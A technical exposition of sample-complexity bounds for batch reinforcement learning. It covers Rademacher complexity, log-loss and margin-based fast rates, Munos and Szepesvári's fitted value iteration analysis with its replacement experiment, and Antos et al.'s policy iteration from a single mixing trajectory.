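The union bound requires a finite class, but most classes used in practice have real-valued parameters. The simplest remedy is a cover, a finite set of functions that includes one within η of each function in F in the maximum norm. The size of the smallest such set is the covering number N(η). One applies the union bound to the cover and accounts for the distance η separately. If η is about Vmax/n, the additional error in the squared loss is of order Vmax²/n, which is no larger than the sampling error.

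The maximum norm suits reinforcement learning because two functions that are within η of each other also produce targets within γη of each other. The same cover therefore handles both the candidates and the targets. For linear functions of d features, with feature vectors of length at most 1 and weight vectors of length at most Vmax,

N(η) ≤ (1 + 2Vmax/η)^d.

With 100 features and η = Vmax/10⁹, the logarithm is about 2,100. It grows in proportion to the number of features but only logarithmically with the precision.

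Some simple classes have no finite cover of this kind, such as the functions of one variable that jump from 0 to 1 at a threshold. Any two of these functions differ by 1 somewhere, so no finite set comes within 0.4 of them all. The pseudo-dimension of a class is the largest number of points at which one can choose levels, one for each point, so that functions in the class produce every pattern of values above and below those levels. It is only 1 for the threshold functions, and it is d for linear functions of d features. A small pseudo-dimension guarantees small covers when one measures distance only at the sampled points.

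Such measures of capacity are harder to use when FQI reuses one batch. Jiang and Xie explain that if the target function is fixed, each round is an ordinary regression, so results from supervised learning apply. But the actual target function depends on the whole dataset, so the analysis uses a union bound over possible targets, and replacing that bound with a finer measure of capacity has proved difficult.

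### Rademacher complexity

Duan, Jin and Li (2021), in *Risk Bounds and Rademacher Complexity in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, use a measure that depends on the data distribution. They attach a random sign σᵢ, +1 or −1 with equal probability, to each of n sampled points xᵢ and ask how well the class can match the signs:

R_n(F) = E[sup over f in F of (1/n) Σ σᵢf(xᵢ)].

A class that can correlate strongly with pure noise can also overfit.

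They study problems with a fixed number of steps H, rewards between 0 and 1, and a separate function and a separate set of n independent samples for every step. FQI works backwards from the last step. When it fits the function for step h, the target comes from step h+1 and hence from other data, which removes the dependence problem. The separate functions have another advantage. The regression error at step h is the difference between the function for that step and the Bellman update of the next one, which is also the Bellman error of the whole sequence. FQI therefore gets a bound with a single factor of H:

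loss ≤ 2H√(C·E),

where E is the squared Bellman error averaged over the steps.

In Duan and colleagues' basic theorem for FQI, E is at most the inherent Bellman error plus terms of the order of the Rademacher complexity, which typically falls like n^(−1/2). Because the loss depends on √E, this gives the slow rate. To obtain the fast rate, they use local Rademacher complexity, which considers only functions within a squared distance r of the best one. For linear functions, this local complexity is of order √(rd/n). Setting it equal to r gives the critical radius, r = d/n, which replaces the Rademacher complexity in the bound. The calculation resembles the quadratic in the Bernstein argument, where the fluctuations also shrink as the error shrinks.

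The table gives the results for three kinds of function class, omitting constants. The sparse functions use at most s of d Gaussian features, and κ limits how unevenly any s of these features vary.

| Class | Rademacher complexity | Critical radius |
|---|---|---|
| Finite | H√(ln\|F\|/n) | H·ln\|F\|/n |
| Linear, d features | H√(d/n) | d/n |
| Sparse linear | H√(κs·ln d/n) | κs·ln d/n |

If s = 10 of d = 10,000 features matter, s·ln d is about 92, compared with 10,000 for the full linear class. For kernel methods, which fit smooth functions in a space that may have infinitely many dimensions, the result depends on how quickly the kernel's eigenvalues decay.

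The minimax method requires more. Its bound includes the complexity of G and of the maxima V_f, and taking a maximum over |A| actions can multiply the complexity by up to √2·|A|. Duan and colleagues' fast rate in terms of these separate complexities also assumes that another concentrability coefficient, for policies that start from the data distribution at each step, is bounded. They conjecture that a bound of this form needs some such assumption. Another version of the bound measures the complexity of F, G and the loss jointly. It does not need this assumption, and it recovers Chen and Jiang's rate for finite classes.

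Low capacity is not enough without completeness. Duan and colleagues prove that for any algorithm and any number of states S there are an MDP with one action and a class of just two functions for which the expected squared Bellman error exceeds the better function's by at least the order of

min(1, √S/n).

With 10³⁰ states, n must be of order 10¹⁵ before this limit starts to fall, although ln|F| is only 0.7. The result applies to data with one next state per state-action pair. With two independent next states per pair, there is a bound that depends only on capacity and holds for any MDP, however poorly F fits it.

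### Changing the loss function

The bounds so far allow for the largest variance that targets between 0 and Vmax can have. Many problems are less noisy. Ayoub, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Switching the Loss Reduces the Cost in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, consider costs instead of rewards, scaled so that the total discounted cost of any trajectory lies between 0 and 1. They keep FQI but replace the squared loss with the log-loss. For a prediction p and a target y, both between 0 and 1, it is

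y·ln(1/p) + (1−y)·ln(1/(1−p)).

The mean of the targets minimises both losses when the class is unrestricted. The minimisers differ when a restricted class has to trade errors at some pairs against errors at others. If the true mean is m, a small error e raises the expected log-loss by about e²/(2m(1−m)), so an error at m = 0.01 raises the loss about 25 times as much as an equal error at m = 0.5. This weighting is sensible because a variable between 0 and 1 with mean m has a variance of at most m(1−m). Targets with means near 0 or 1 therefore vary little, and the log-loss makes the regression fit them closely.

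Let c* be the expected cost of an optimal policy. Under i.i.d. data, completeness and a finite C, Ayoub and colleagues prove that the loss after k rounds is, up to logarithmic factors, at most of order

1/(1−γ)² · (√(c*·C·ln(|F|/δ)/n) + C·ln(|F|/δ)/((1−γ)²n) + γᵏ).

If an optimal policy reliably reaches its goal at no cost, c* is zero and the loss falls as 1/n. The required sample size then grows as 1/ε instead of 1/ε². In the numerical example without constants, it drops from 7 × 10⁸ to 7 × 10⁷, and at ε = 0.001 it would be 1,000 times smaller. The dependence on C and on the horizon does not improve. If c* is close to 1, the leading term is the same as for the squared loss.

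The proof replaces the μ-weighted norm with the Hellinger distance, which is more sensitive to differences between probabilities near 0 and 1, and shows that the Bellman operator is a contraction in this distance. In experiments on tasks where the optimal policy reliably reaches the goal, FQI needed fewer samples with log-loss than with squared loss. Ayoub and colleagues also cite a counterexample by Foster and Krishnamurthy (2021) for problems with a single decision, in which squared loss cannot exploit a small optimal cost, so the difference between the losses is not just due to weaknesses in the older proofs.

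*The Central Role of the Loss Function in Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Kallus and Sun, 2024) calls a bound first-order if it scales with the optimal cost. The paper also proves second-order bounds, which scale with the variance of a policy's cost, for algorithms that fit the whole distribution of the cost by maximum likelihood. Second-order bounds are sharper because a total cost between 0 and 1 cannot have a variance above its mean. For example, a policy whose total cost is always 0.5 has zero variance, which tightens a second-order bound but not a first-order one.

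### Margins between actions

A better rate is also possible without a more accurate estimate of Q*, because the greedy policy depends only on which action has the highest score in each state. The margin of a state is the difference in Q* between its best and second-best actions. If f differs from Q* by at most e at every state-action pair, the greedy policy can choose a wrong action only in states with a margin of at most 2e, and the Q* value of that action is at most 2e below that of the best action.

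Suppose that, under the distribution of states the policy visits, the probability of a margin of at most t is no more than (t/t₀)^α for some constants t₀ and α. The average loss per decision is then at most

2e·(2e/t₀)^α,

which is of order e^(1+α). With α = 1 and an error e that falls like n^(−1/2), the loss falls like 1/n. If every margin is larger than t₀, the loss is exactly zero as soon as e is below t₀/2. *Fast Rates for the Regret of Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Kallus and Uehara, 2021) applies this idea to FQI and Bellman residual minimisation and obtains a rate of 1/n for linear classes.

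The calculation assumes a small error at every pair, which regression under μ does not guarantee. With only a root-mean-square error e under the visited distribution, treating states with small and large margins separately gives a loss of order e^((2+2α)/(2+α)). For α = 1 the loss falls like n^(−2/3), still faster than n^(−1/2). Transferring the error from μ to the visited distribution still requires concentrability. The learner also cannot check the margins in advance, because they depend on the unknown Q*.

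## Szepesvári and Munos: fitted value iteration with a simulator

Chen and Jiang's bounds refine an older analysis in which the learner has a simulator instead of a fixed dataset. Szepesvári and Munos first published that analysis in a 2005 conference paper, *Finite Time Bounds for Sampling Based Fitted Value Iteration*. The 2008 journal version by Munos and Szepesvári keeps the algorithm and proof strategy, and adds full proofs, an explicit rate of convergence, a comparison of fresh and reused samples, and a bound that remains meaningful when the function class does not fit the problem. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) still opens its chapter on continuous state spaces with this algorithm and its main theorem.

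### The algorithm

Sampling-based fitted value iteration learns a function V of the state alone. For such functions the Bellman operator is

(TV)(s) = max over a of {R(s, a) + γE[V(s')]}, with s' ∼ P(s, a).

The user chooses a distribution μ over states, a function class F, a starting function V₀ in F and an exponent p ≥ 1. Round k then has four steps:

1. Draw N base states s₁, …, s_N independently from μ.
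2. For every base state and every action, draw M rewards and next states from the simulator.
3. For each base state, average r + γVₖ(s') over the M draws for each action, and let V̂(sᵢ) be the largest of these averages.
4. Let Vₖ₊₁ be the function f in F with the smallest sum of |f(sᵢ) − V̂(sᵢ)|^p.

With p = 2, step 4 is a least-squares fit. The multi-sample variant repeats all four steps in every round, while the single-sample variant carries out steps 1 and 2 once and reuses the draws. After K rounds, the algorithm outputs the greedy policy of V_K.

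V depends only on the state, so choosing the greedy action again requires an expectation over next states. Munos and Szepesvári therefore also analyse a policy that estimates this expectation for each action at every decision by averaging simulator samples. Their proof requires actions whose values are within (1−γ)ε/8 of the best, where ε is the permitted sampling loss. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, this tolerance is 0.0125. Sampling error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of draws, so each decision needs on the order of 1/0.0125² = 6,400 draws per action, ignoring constant factors. The factor 2γ in the loss bound also becomes 4γ for this policy.

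### Why one next state is not enough

Step 3 takes a maximum over noisy averages, which biases the result upwards. Suppose a state has two actions, each of which gives a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability and then ends the process. The state's value is 0.5. With M = 1, the backup is the larger of two sampled rewards. It equals 1 with probability 0.75, so its mean is 0.75. The mean falls to about 0.588 with M = 10 and 0.528 with M = 100.

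In general, the expected maximum of several averages is at least the maximum of their expectations. Drawing more base states does not remove this bias, because the regression then converges to the mean of the backups, here 0.75. If the agent stays in this state forever and γ = 0.9, the true value is 5, but the algorithm with M = 1 converges to 7.5. It would rank this state above one that always gives a reward of 0.6 per step, which has a true value of 6.

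M therefore has to grow as N grows. Munos and Szepesvári point out that in ordinary regression M > 1 would be wasteful, because a new base state with its own label is always better than another label for an old one.

### The error of a single round

Write ‖g‖_p,μ for the p-th root of the μ-average of |g(s)|^p, and d(TV, F) for the smallest distance in this norm between TV and any function in F. Lemma 1 concerns one round that starts from a fixed function V and returns V′. With probability at least 1−δ,

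‖V′ − TV‖_p,μ ≤ d(TV, F) + ε,

provided that

N > 128·(8Vmax/ε)^(2p) · (ln(1/δ) + ln(32𝒩)),

M > 8·(R̂ + γVmax)²/ε² · (ln(1/δ) + ln(8N|A|)).

Here 𝒩 is a covering number of F at the sampled points, and R̂ bounds the size of any random reward. The 8 at the start of the condition on M should be 32, because the quantities the algorithm averages lie in an interval of length 2(R̂ + γVmax). The correction does not change the rates.

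The proof compares V′ with f*, the function in F closest to TV:

1. Replace the μ-average in ‖V′ − TV‖_p,μ by the average over the N base states.
2. Replace TV by the backups V̂.
3. Replace V′ by f*. This cannot reduce the distance, because V′ is the best fit to the backups in F.
4. Replace V̂ by TV again.
5. Return from the base states to μ.

Steps 1 and 5 each add at most ε/4 to the bound if N is large enough, by an inequality of Pollard's that holds for all functions in F at once. Steps 2 and 4 each add at most ε/4 if M is large enough, by Hoeffding's inequality. The remaining term is the distance from f* to TV, which is d(TV, F).

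The exponent 2p arises because Pollard's inequality controls averages of p-th powers. For an error of ε in the norm, the proof needs an error of order ε^p in those averages. Sampling error falls like 1/√N, so N grows like 1/ε^(2p). M only has to be large enough for ordinary averages to be accurate, so it grows like 1/ε² for every p.

The constants are very large. For a class of a million functions, two actions, p = 2, δ = 0.05, R̂ + γVmax = Vmax and error ε = 0.1·Vmax, the lemma requires about 10¹¹ base states and, with the corrected constant, 10⁵ next states for each action at each base state.

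### The loss after K rounds

Errors can grow over the rounds even when each round adds only a small one. In *Finite-Time Bounds for Sampling-Based Fitted Dynamic Programming*, Munos attributes this to a mismatch of norms: a Bellman update followed by a regression need not contract distances in the maximum norm or in a p-norm.

Munos and Szepesvári get around this by replacing T with linear operators. Let eₖ = TVₖ − Vₖ₊₁ be the error of round k, let πₖ be the greedy policy of Vₖ, and let (P^π g)(s) be the expected value of g at the next state under π. Then, at every state,

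γP^πₖ(V* − Vₖ) + eₖ ≤ V* − Vₖ₊₁ ≤ γP^π*(V* − Vₖ) + eₖ.

The upper bound holds because TVₖ is at least the value of taking the optimal policy's action and then collecting Vₖ. The lower bound holds because following πₖ for one step and acting optimally afterwards is worth at most V*. Applying the inequalities K times produces products of the operators P^π, which average each round's error over the states the agent could reach some number of steps later. The m-step coefficients c(m) then bound these averages in terms of averages under μ.

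The result is Theorem 2. If the discounted-average coefficient C_ρ,μ is finite, then for any ε and δ there are K, N and M such that, with probability at least 1−δ,

‖V* − V^π_K‖_p,ρ ≤ 2γ/(1−γ)² · C_ρ,μ^(1/p) · d(TF, F) + ε.

The left-hand side is the loss, averaged over start states from ρ. For p = 1 it is the expected loss, and larger p gives more weight to the start states with the largest losses. On the right, d(TF, F) is the inherent Bellman error in the p-norm, which does not shrink with more data. The factor C_ρ,μ^(1/p) accounts for the change of distribution, and 2γ/(1−γ)² accounts for the accumulation of error over rounds and time steps. The last term, ε, covers the sampling error and the error from stopping after K rounds. K needs to be of order ln(Vmax/(ε(1−γ)²))/ln(1/γ), which is roughly 1/(1−γ) times a logarithm.

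The cost in samples is steeper. To reach a total sampling loss of ε, the proof runs each round at accuracy

ε(1−γ)²/(4γC_ρ,μ^(1/p)).

Substituting this into Lemma 1 for p = 2, with ε now a fraction of Vmax, makes N grow like C_ρ,μ²/(ε⁴(1−γ)⁸). This is the slow rate from the previous section, with C_ρ,μ in place of C. M adds a factor of C_ρ,μ/(ε²(1−γ)⁴). In the theorem as printed, 1/(1−γ) enters N and M directly only through its logarithm, but this step of the proof introduces powers of it.

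If the one-step coefficient C_μ is finite, the same bound holds in the maximum norm, with C_μ^(1/p) in place of C_ρ,μ^(1/p). This follows because C_ρ,μ is at most C_μ for every ρ, so the argument can be repeated for each state with ρ putting all its probability on that state.

A larger p reduces the coefficient's effect on the bound but makes the required N grow faster as the error of a round shrinks. With a coefficient of 100, the factor in the bound is 100 for p = 1, 10 for p = 2 and about 3.2 for p = 4. Halving the error of a round multiplies the required N by 4, 16 and 256 respectively.

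The conference paper's maximum-norm bound is weaker because it uses the full coefficient instead of its p-th root. The paper also assumes that the inherent Bellman error is at most (1−γ)²ε/(4C), where C is the relevant coefficient or its root, and concludes that the loss is at most ε. It gives no guarantee for function classes with a larger inherent Bellman error, whereas the journal version includes this error as a term in the bound.

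Fitted value iteration can fail even when F contains V*. Munos and Szepesvári cite counterexamples by Baird (1995) and by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1996) in which the iterates diverge even though the backups are exact and a linear class represents V* perfectly. The inherent Bellman error of those classes is infinite, so Theorem 2 gives no guarantee for them. Restricting the regression to "averagers", such as nearest-neighbour smoothing, ensures convergence because they never increase distances in the maximum norm, but it excludes neural networks and most other flexible classes.

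### Larger function classes for smooth problems

With a fixed function class, the inherent Bellman error sets a minimum for the loss bound that more data cannot reduce. Munos and Szepesvári show that for smooth problems this minimum goes to zero if the class grows with the amount of data, a property called consistency.

Smoothness here means that a small change in the state causes only a small change in the expected reward and in the distribution of the next state. In the simplest case, moving the state by a distance h changes the reward by at most L_r·h and the next-state distribution by at most L_P·h in total variation, which adds up the absolute differences in probability. For every function V bounded by Vmax, TV then changes by at most

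(L_r + γVmax·L_P)·h.

The limit is the same however irregular V is, because the expectation over next states smooths it out. All the regression targets therefore lie in one fixed set of smooth functions. Standard families such as polynomials and wavelets can approximate every function in this set to any accuracy if they are large enough, so the inherent Bellman error goes to zero as F grows. In general, enlarging F can increase this error because new functions bring new targets, but in a smooth problem the new targets are no harder to fit than the old ones.

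It follows (Corollary 4) that, for any ε and δ, a large enough class and enough samples give a loss of at most ε with probability at least 1−δ, provided that the capacity of the class grows more slowly than its index and C_ρ,μ is finite. The algorithm can be run without knowing L_r or L_P, but it must truncate the candidate functions at ±Vmax, which makes the exact fit hard to compute. Munos and Szepesvári note that fitting first and truncating afterwards is also consistent.

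The condition on transitions excludes many deterministic systems. If each state leads with certainty to a different next state, the next-state distributions of any two states do not overlap, so their total variation distance is 2 however close the states are. C_ρ,μ can still be finite in such a system, but the corollary does not apply.

Consistency also does not guarantee a reasonable sample size. Munos and Szepesvári cite a lower bound by Chow and Tsitsiklis (1989) for smooth problems with d-dimensional states and bounded transition densities. Any algorithm that approximates V* to accuracy ε on all of them needs on the order of 1/ε^d queries for some problem in the class. With ten dimensions and ε = 0.1, that is about 10¹⁰ queries. A small C_μ does not prevent this, because the difficulty comes from how many different functions V* could be.

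### The rate for a fixed budget

Theorem 2 leaves open how to divide a budget between base states and next states. For a class with pseudo-dimension D, the proof gives an estimation error of order

(D/N)^(1/(2p)) + (1/M)^(1/2),

apart from logarithms and the factors for the horizon and concentrability. Let n = N·M be the number of next states per action in one round. The best division makes the two terms equal, so N = D·M^p. Together with N·M = n this gives

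M = (n/D)^(1/(p+1)), N = D^(1/(p+1))·n^(p/(p+1)),

and an error of order (n/D)^(−1/(2p+2)). For p = 2 the error falls like n^(−1/6). If D is 1 and the budget is a million, the best division is 10,000 base states with 100 next states per action.

Munos and Szepesvári compare this with regression, where the labels have no upward bias and M = 1 is enough. Their technique gives n^(−1/4) for regression, and a more elaborate one gives n^(−1/2) but with a larger constant on the approximation error. They expect the more elaborate technique to improve the bound for fitted value iteration too, but do not carry out the analysis.

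| Method, p = 2 | Error | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted value iteration, proved | n^(−1/6) | 64 times as much |
| Fitted value iteration, expected with the better technique | n^(−1/4) | 16 times as much |
| Regression, same technique | n^(−1/4) | 16 times as much |
| Regression, better technique | n^(−1/2) | 4 times as much |

Fitted value iteration needs more samples than regression only because it uses extra next states to reduce the bias of the maximum.

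### What action values would save

Munos and Szepesvári remark that switching to action-value functions would probably remove this inefficiency. The target would then use the maximum of known values of f at the sampled next state instead of a maximum over noisy averages, so a single next state would give an unbiased target, as in FQI. However, the function class would be larger, with its pseudo-dimension growing from D to |A|·D.

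Later results support the remark. *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (2019) proves that a sample size of order 1/ε² is enough for FQI to reach an estimation error of ε, which is the n^(−1/2) rate. The bound multiplies the inherent Bellman error by two, much as Munos and Szepesvári expected of the better technique. Chen and Jiang's fast rate for FQI also uses one next state per data point.

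However, action values can be harder to represent. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) compares the two methods on the Brock–Mirman growth model, in which a planner divides output between consumption and capital. With polynomials in the logarithm of capital, fitted value iteration reaches an error of 0.001, while FQI stalls at 1.65. These polynomials can represent V* but not Q*, which contains fractional powers of capital for a fixed action. FQI converges with a nonlinear model that matches the form of Q*. The better method therefore depends on the function class as well as the number of samples.

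### Fresh samples or one reused sample

With fresh samples, the data in round k are independent of Vₖ, so Lemma 1 applies to each round separately. When the algorithm reuses one sample, Vₖ depends on the same draws that the next backup will average. An overestimate from a lucky draw could then compound from round to round.

Lemma 2 handles this by requiring accuracy for every function that could be Vₖ. The condition on N now involves the capacity of the set of differences f − Tg, with f and g in F. The condition on M involves the capacity of F, where previously it involved only the number of base states and actions. Write D′ for the pseudo-dimension of the set of differences. For a total budget of n next states per action over all rounds, the optimised errors are of order

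(n/(K·D))^(−1/(2p+2)) with fresh samples,

(n/(D′·D))^(−1/(2p+2)) with one reused sample.

Drawing fresh samples at each iteration divides the budget by K, and reusing samples in effect divides it by D′, so by this comparison reuse is better when K > D′. Munos and Szepesvári find that the best K is of order 1/ln(1/γ), or roughly 1/(1−γ), which is about 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. For a given class, reuse therefore becomes more attractive as γ approaches 1.

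The set of differences contains a shifted copy of F for each g, so D′ is at least D. For a linear class with 1,000 features, reusing samples would therefore give the better bound only after more than 1,000 rounds. However, this compares only upper bounds. In Chen and Jiang's analysis of FQI, reuse increases the logarithm by a factor of at most two, and it gives the better bound after far fewer rounds.

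The evidence for reusing samples is stronger for finite problems. *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (2012) studies a method that estimates the transition probabilities once, from simulator samples, and then runs value iteration on Q-functions in the estimated model, so every round uses the same sample. The main result of *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal* (2019) is that planning in such an estimated model achieves the best possible worst-case sample complexity.

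Munos and Szepesvári studied sample reuse partly to prepare for problems in which the samples are given or hard to obtain. The single-sample variant already computes its policy from a fixed dataset, but that dataset contains M next states for every action at every base state. In batch learning, a log normally contains only one action and one next state for each state. Q-functions remove the need for the extra actions and next states, since a regression on state-action pairs can use whichever action the log contains. With this change and p = 2, the single-sample variant becomes FQI.

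### The replacement experiment

Both papers test the algorithm on a problem with a known solution. The state x measures how much a product, such as a car, has been used. In each period the owner either keeps it, at a maintenance cost of 4x, or replaces it at a cost of 30. Use then grows by an exponentially distributed amount with mean 2, starting from zero after a replacement. With γ = 0.6, the optimal policy replaces the product once x exceeds about 4.87. V* falls from −18.67 for a new product to −48.67 at this threshold and is constant beyond it.

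The algorithm fits polynomials to backups at base states drawn uniformly from [0, 10]. The one-step coefficient C_μ is 5, so for p = 2 the inherent Bellman error is multiplied by 7.5 × √5 ≈ 17. In the conference version of the theorem, the factor would be 37.5.

The conference paper gives the largest error of the final function V_K for several settings:

| N | M | Degree | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
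| 100 | 10 | 2 | 3.09 |
| 100 | 10 | 3 | 2.41 |
| 100 | 10 | 4 | 1.23 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 2.04 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 4 | 0.78 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 0.56 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 20 | 0.35 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 30 | 0.21 |

Degree 10 gives a larger error than degree 4 with the small sample, because the polynomial fits the noise, but a smaller error with the large sample. A thousand times more data reduces the error at degree 4 only from 1.23 to 0.78, whereas raising the degree as well reduces it to 0.21. The theory predicts this pattern for a growing function class. The journal version, which averages over 100 runs and uses degrees up to 50, also finds that the error falls and then rises as the degree increases. It reports the error of V_K because the loss of the greedy policy shrank too quickly to be informative.

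The journal version also compares drawing fresh samples in each round with reusing one set throughout, using polynomials of degree 5, N = 100 and ten rounds. The multi-sample variant drew M = 10 next states per state and action in each round, and the single-sample variant drew M = 100 once, so both used 10,000 next states per action in total. Over 50 runs, reusing samples considerably reduced the variance of the estimates and hardly increased their bias. In both variants the error peaked at the replacement threshold, where V* has a kink that a polynomial cannot reproduce, and was also larger near the ends of the interval.

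Reuse therefore performed better at γ = 0.6, although its advantage in the bounds is largest when γ is near 1. Part of its advantage in the experiment may come from the larger M, which also reduces the upward bias of the maximum. The experiment uses only one state dimension and one discount factor, so it does not test how the advantage changes with the horizon or the size of the function class.

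## Antos, Szepesvári and Munos: policy iteration from a single trajectory

Fitted value iteration needs a simulator that can return to a chosen state and try every action there. Antos and colleagues removed this requirement in a 2006 conference paper that used only one recorded run of the system under its existing controller. In the journal version, published online in 2007 and in print in 2008, they say they know of no earlier finite-sample guarantee for learning a policy in a continuous state space from a single trajectory of another policy.

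### The data and the algorithm

The run has N steps, each with a state sₜ, an action aₜ and a reward rₜ. The actions come from a fixed behaviour policy π_b, whose probabilities the learner knows and which takes each of the finitely many actions with probability at least π_min > 0 in every state. The system is in a steady state, so every sₜ has the same distribution μ. As with fitted value iteration, μ is a distribution over states here, and the norm ‖·‖_μ averages uniformly over actions.

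The algorithm is a form of policy iteration, which alternates between estimating the Q-function of the current policy and switching to the greedy policy of that estimate. The Q-function of a policy π is the fixed point of the evaluation operator

(T^π f)(s, a) = R(s, a) + γE[f(s', π(s'))],

which uses the action of π at the next state where T takes the maximum. From a starting function f₀, round k proceeds as follows:

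1. Let πₖ be the greedy policy of fₖ₋₁.
2. For each candidate f in F, compute the targets yₜ = rₜ + γf(sₜ₊₁, πₖ(sₜ₊₁)).
3. Let fₖ be the candidate that minimises the maximum over h in F of the weighted average of (f(sₜ, aₜ) − yₜ)² − (h(sₜ, aₜ) − yₜ)².

Step 3 uses the minimax objective with πₖ's evaluation operator in place of T, and F also serves as the auxiliary class. Every round reuses the whole trajectory. After K rounds, the algorithm outputs π̂, the greedy policy with respect to the last function.

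The weight of step t in the average is

1/(|A|·π_b(aₜ | sₜ)).

Suppose there are two actions, and the existing controller takes the first 90% of the time. Steps with the first action then get a weight of about 0.56 and steps with the second a weight of 5, so each action contributes half of the total weight. Antos and colleagues weight the actions equally because the controller may well prefer bad ones, so how often it takes an action is no reason to fit that action more closely. They do not reweight the states in the same way, because the learner would have to estimate the density of μ. They say that leaving the actions unweighted would not change the results much.

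When some actions are rare, a few heavily weighted steps dominate the average, and the sample size that the theorem requires grows roughly as 1/(|A|·π_min)². For the 90/10 controller, this is 25 times the requirement for a controller that picks both actions equally often. If the controller never takes a particular action, the method can still learn, but only as if that action did not exist.

### Theorem 4

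The main theorem states that, with probability at least 1−δ,

‖Q* − Q^π̂‖_ρ ≤ 2γ/(1−γ)² · [√C_ρ,μ · (E(F) + e_N) + γ^(K/2)·Rmax].

E(F) measures how well the function class fits the problem, and e_N is the estimation error. Up to constants and some logarithmic factors,

e_N = ((V·ln N + ln(K/δ))^(1+1/κ)/N)^(1/4),

where V measures the capacity of F and κ describes how quickly the trajectory forgets its past.

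The left-hand side differs slightly from the loss V* − V^π̂. At each (s, a), Q* − Q^π̂ equals γ times the expected loss at the next state, so the norm leaves out the policy's first decision. Bounding the full loss takes further work. Munos's tutorial notes give a bound on this loss with the factor 2γ/(1−γ)³, which is 1,800 for γ = 0.9, compared with 180 in Theorem 4.

E(F) combines two errors, in which π ranges over the greedy policies of all functions in F:

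E_∞ = sup over π of inf over f in F of ‖f − T^π f‖_μ,

E₁ = sup over π and over f in F of inf over g in F of ‖g − T^π f‖_μ,

E(F) = √(E_∞² + E₁²).

E_∞ is the smallest Bellman error F can achieve for the worst-case policy. It is zero if F contains the Q-function of every such policy. E₁ is the largest distance from a one-step image T^π f to F. In the two-state example of the second section, where F contains the true values but not the updates of neighbouring functions, E_∞ is zero and E₁ is about 0.53. If F contains T^π f for every f in F and every greedy π, then E₁ is zero by definition, and E_∞ is zero because applying T^π repeatedly makes the Bellman error arbitrarily small.

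Both errors appear in the bound for a single round. Let Δ be the largest difference, over all f and h in F, between the minimax loss on the data and its expectation. Then:

1. The squared Bellman error of fₖ is its expected minimax objective plus the squared distance from its one-step image to F. That distance is at most E₁.
2. Since fₖ minimises the objective on the data, its expected objective is at most 2Δ above the smallest in F.
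3. The smallest expected objective is at most the smallest squared Bellman error in F, which is at most E_∞².

Adding these up gives, with π = πₖ,

‖fₖ − T^π fₖ‖²_μ ≤ E_∞² + E₁² + 2Δ.

The difference Δ decreases as N^(−1/2), up to logarithmic factors. The theorem needs the norm rather than its square, so taking the square root gives a rate of N^(−1/4). Antos and colleagues regard this rate as an artefact of the proof. They expect a different technique to give N^(−1/2), but with E(F) multiplied by a constant greater than one.

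The other factors come from error propagation, which holds for any sequence of functions, however the learner obtained them. One factor of 1/(1−γ) converts a Bellman error into an error in the policy's estimated value, and the other adds up the errors over the rounds. √C_ρ,μ has the same role as in fitted value iteration, but the errors are now functions of state-action pairs, so the ratios c(m) must compare distributions over pairs. A deterministic policy puts all its probability on one action in each state, while μ's extension to pairs spreads it evenly over all actions, so the coefficient can be |A| times as large as the one for states alone.

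The last term accounts for stopping after K rounds. Its exponent is K/2 because the proof bounds the squared error and then takes the square root. With γ = 0.9 and Rmax = 1, the term falls below 0.1 after 143 rounds, about twice the 73 that exact value iteration needs. Extra rounds add little to the estimation error, which depends on K only through ln(K/δ). The best K depends on the sample size, the capacity of F and the mixing rate, but not on E(F).

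The constants in the bound are enormous. Consider an example with two equally likely actions, ten linear features per action, γ = 0.9, Rmax = 1, δ = 0.05, 143 rounds and a process that mixes within a few steps. With two actions, C_ρ,μ is at least 2, and even at 2 the trajectory must have about 10²⁵ steps before the estimation error contributes less than 0.1·Vmax to the bound.

### Dependent samples

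The mixing coefficient β(m) measures how much the past of a trajectory still matters after m steps:

β(m) = sup over t of E[sup over B of |P(B | Z₁, …, Zₜ) − P(B)|].

Here Zₜ is the state of the process at time t, and B ranges over all events that depend only on the process from time t + m onward. The process is exponentially β-mixing if β(m) ≤ β·exp(−b·m^κ) for some positive constants β, b and κ.

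For example, suppose a machine has two operating modes and switches between them with probability 0.5% at each step. After it has run for a long time, both modes are equally likely. Knowing the current mode changes the probability of being in it m steps later from 0.5 to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.99^m, so β(m) = 0.5 × 0.99^m. This is 0.18 after 100 steps and 0.00002 after 1,000.

The proof uses a technique by Yu (1994) that makes the data nearly independent by leaving gaps:

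1. Cut the trajectory into 2q blocks of ℓ steps each, so that N = 2qℓ.
2. Take every second block. Each of these blocks is now ℓ steps away from the next.
3. Replace them with independent blocks that have the same distribution internally. The proof adds 2q·β(ℓ+1) to the failure probability to pay for this.
4. Apply Pollard's inequality, the same tool as in the analysis of fitted value iteration, to the q independent blocks.

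For functions with absolute values of at most B, the probability that some average over the trajectory is more than ε from its mean is then at most

16·E[𝒩]·exp(−qε²/(128B²)) + 2q·β(ℓ+1),

where 𝒩 is a covering number of the function class on the independent blocks. Pollard's inequality for independent data has N in the exponent where this bound has q, so q acts as the effective sample size.

Longer blocks reduce the second term but leave fewer blocks for the first. For a million steps of the two-mode machine, keeping the second term below 0.01 takes blocks of about 1,070 steps, which leaves q at about 470. The drop from a million to 470 is partly real and partly a result of the technique. For instance, the fraction of time the machine spends in one mode is as accurate as an average of about 5,000 independent observations.

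With exponential mixing, the necessary block length grows only like a power of ln N, which is why e_N has the exponent 1 + 1/κ instead of the 1 that independent data would give. The learner can run the algorithm without knowing the mixing constants, but some mixing is essential. If the state never changed, the trajectory would contain N copies of one observation, and no method could generalise from it.

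### What independence removes from the proof

With independent transitions, Pollard's inequality applies directly to the N terms of the loss, so the analysis doesn't need blocks, independent copies or mixing constants. In the numerical example, the required number of steps falls from about 10²⁵ to about 10²¹. The steady-state assumption is also unnecessary, because each transition has the same distribution by construction. If the norm uses the distribution of the recorded pairs, the bound no longer contains the action weights or π_min, and the concentrability coefficient accounts for rare actions instead.

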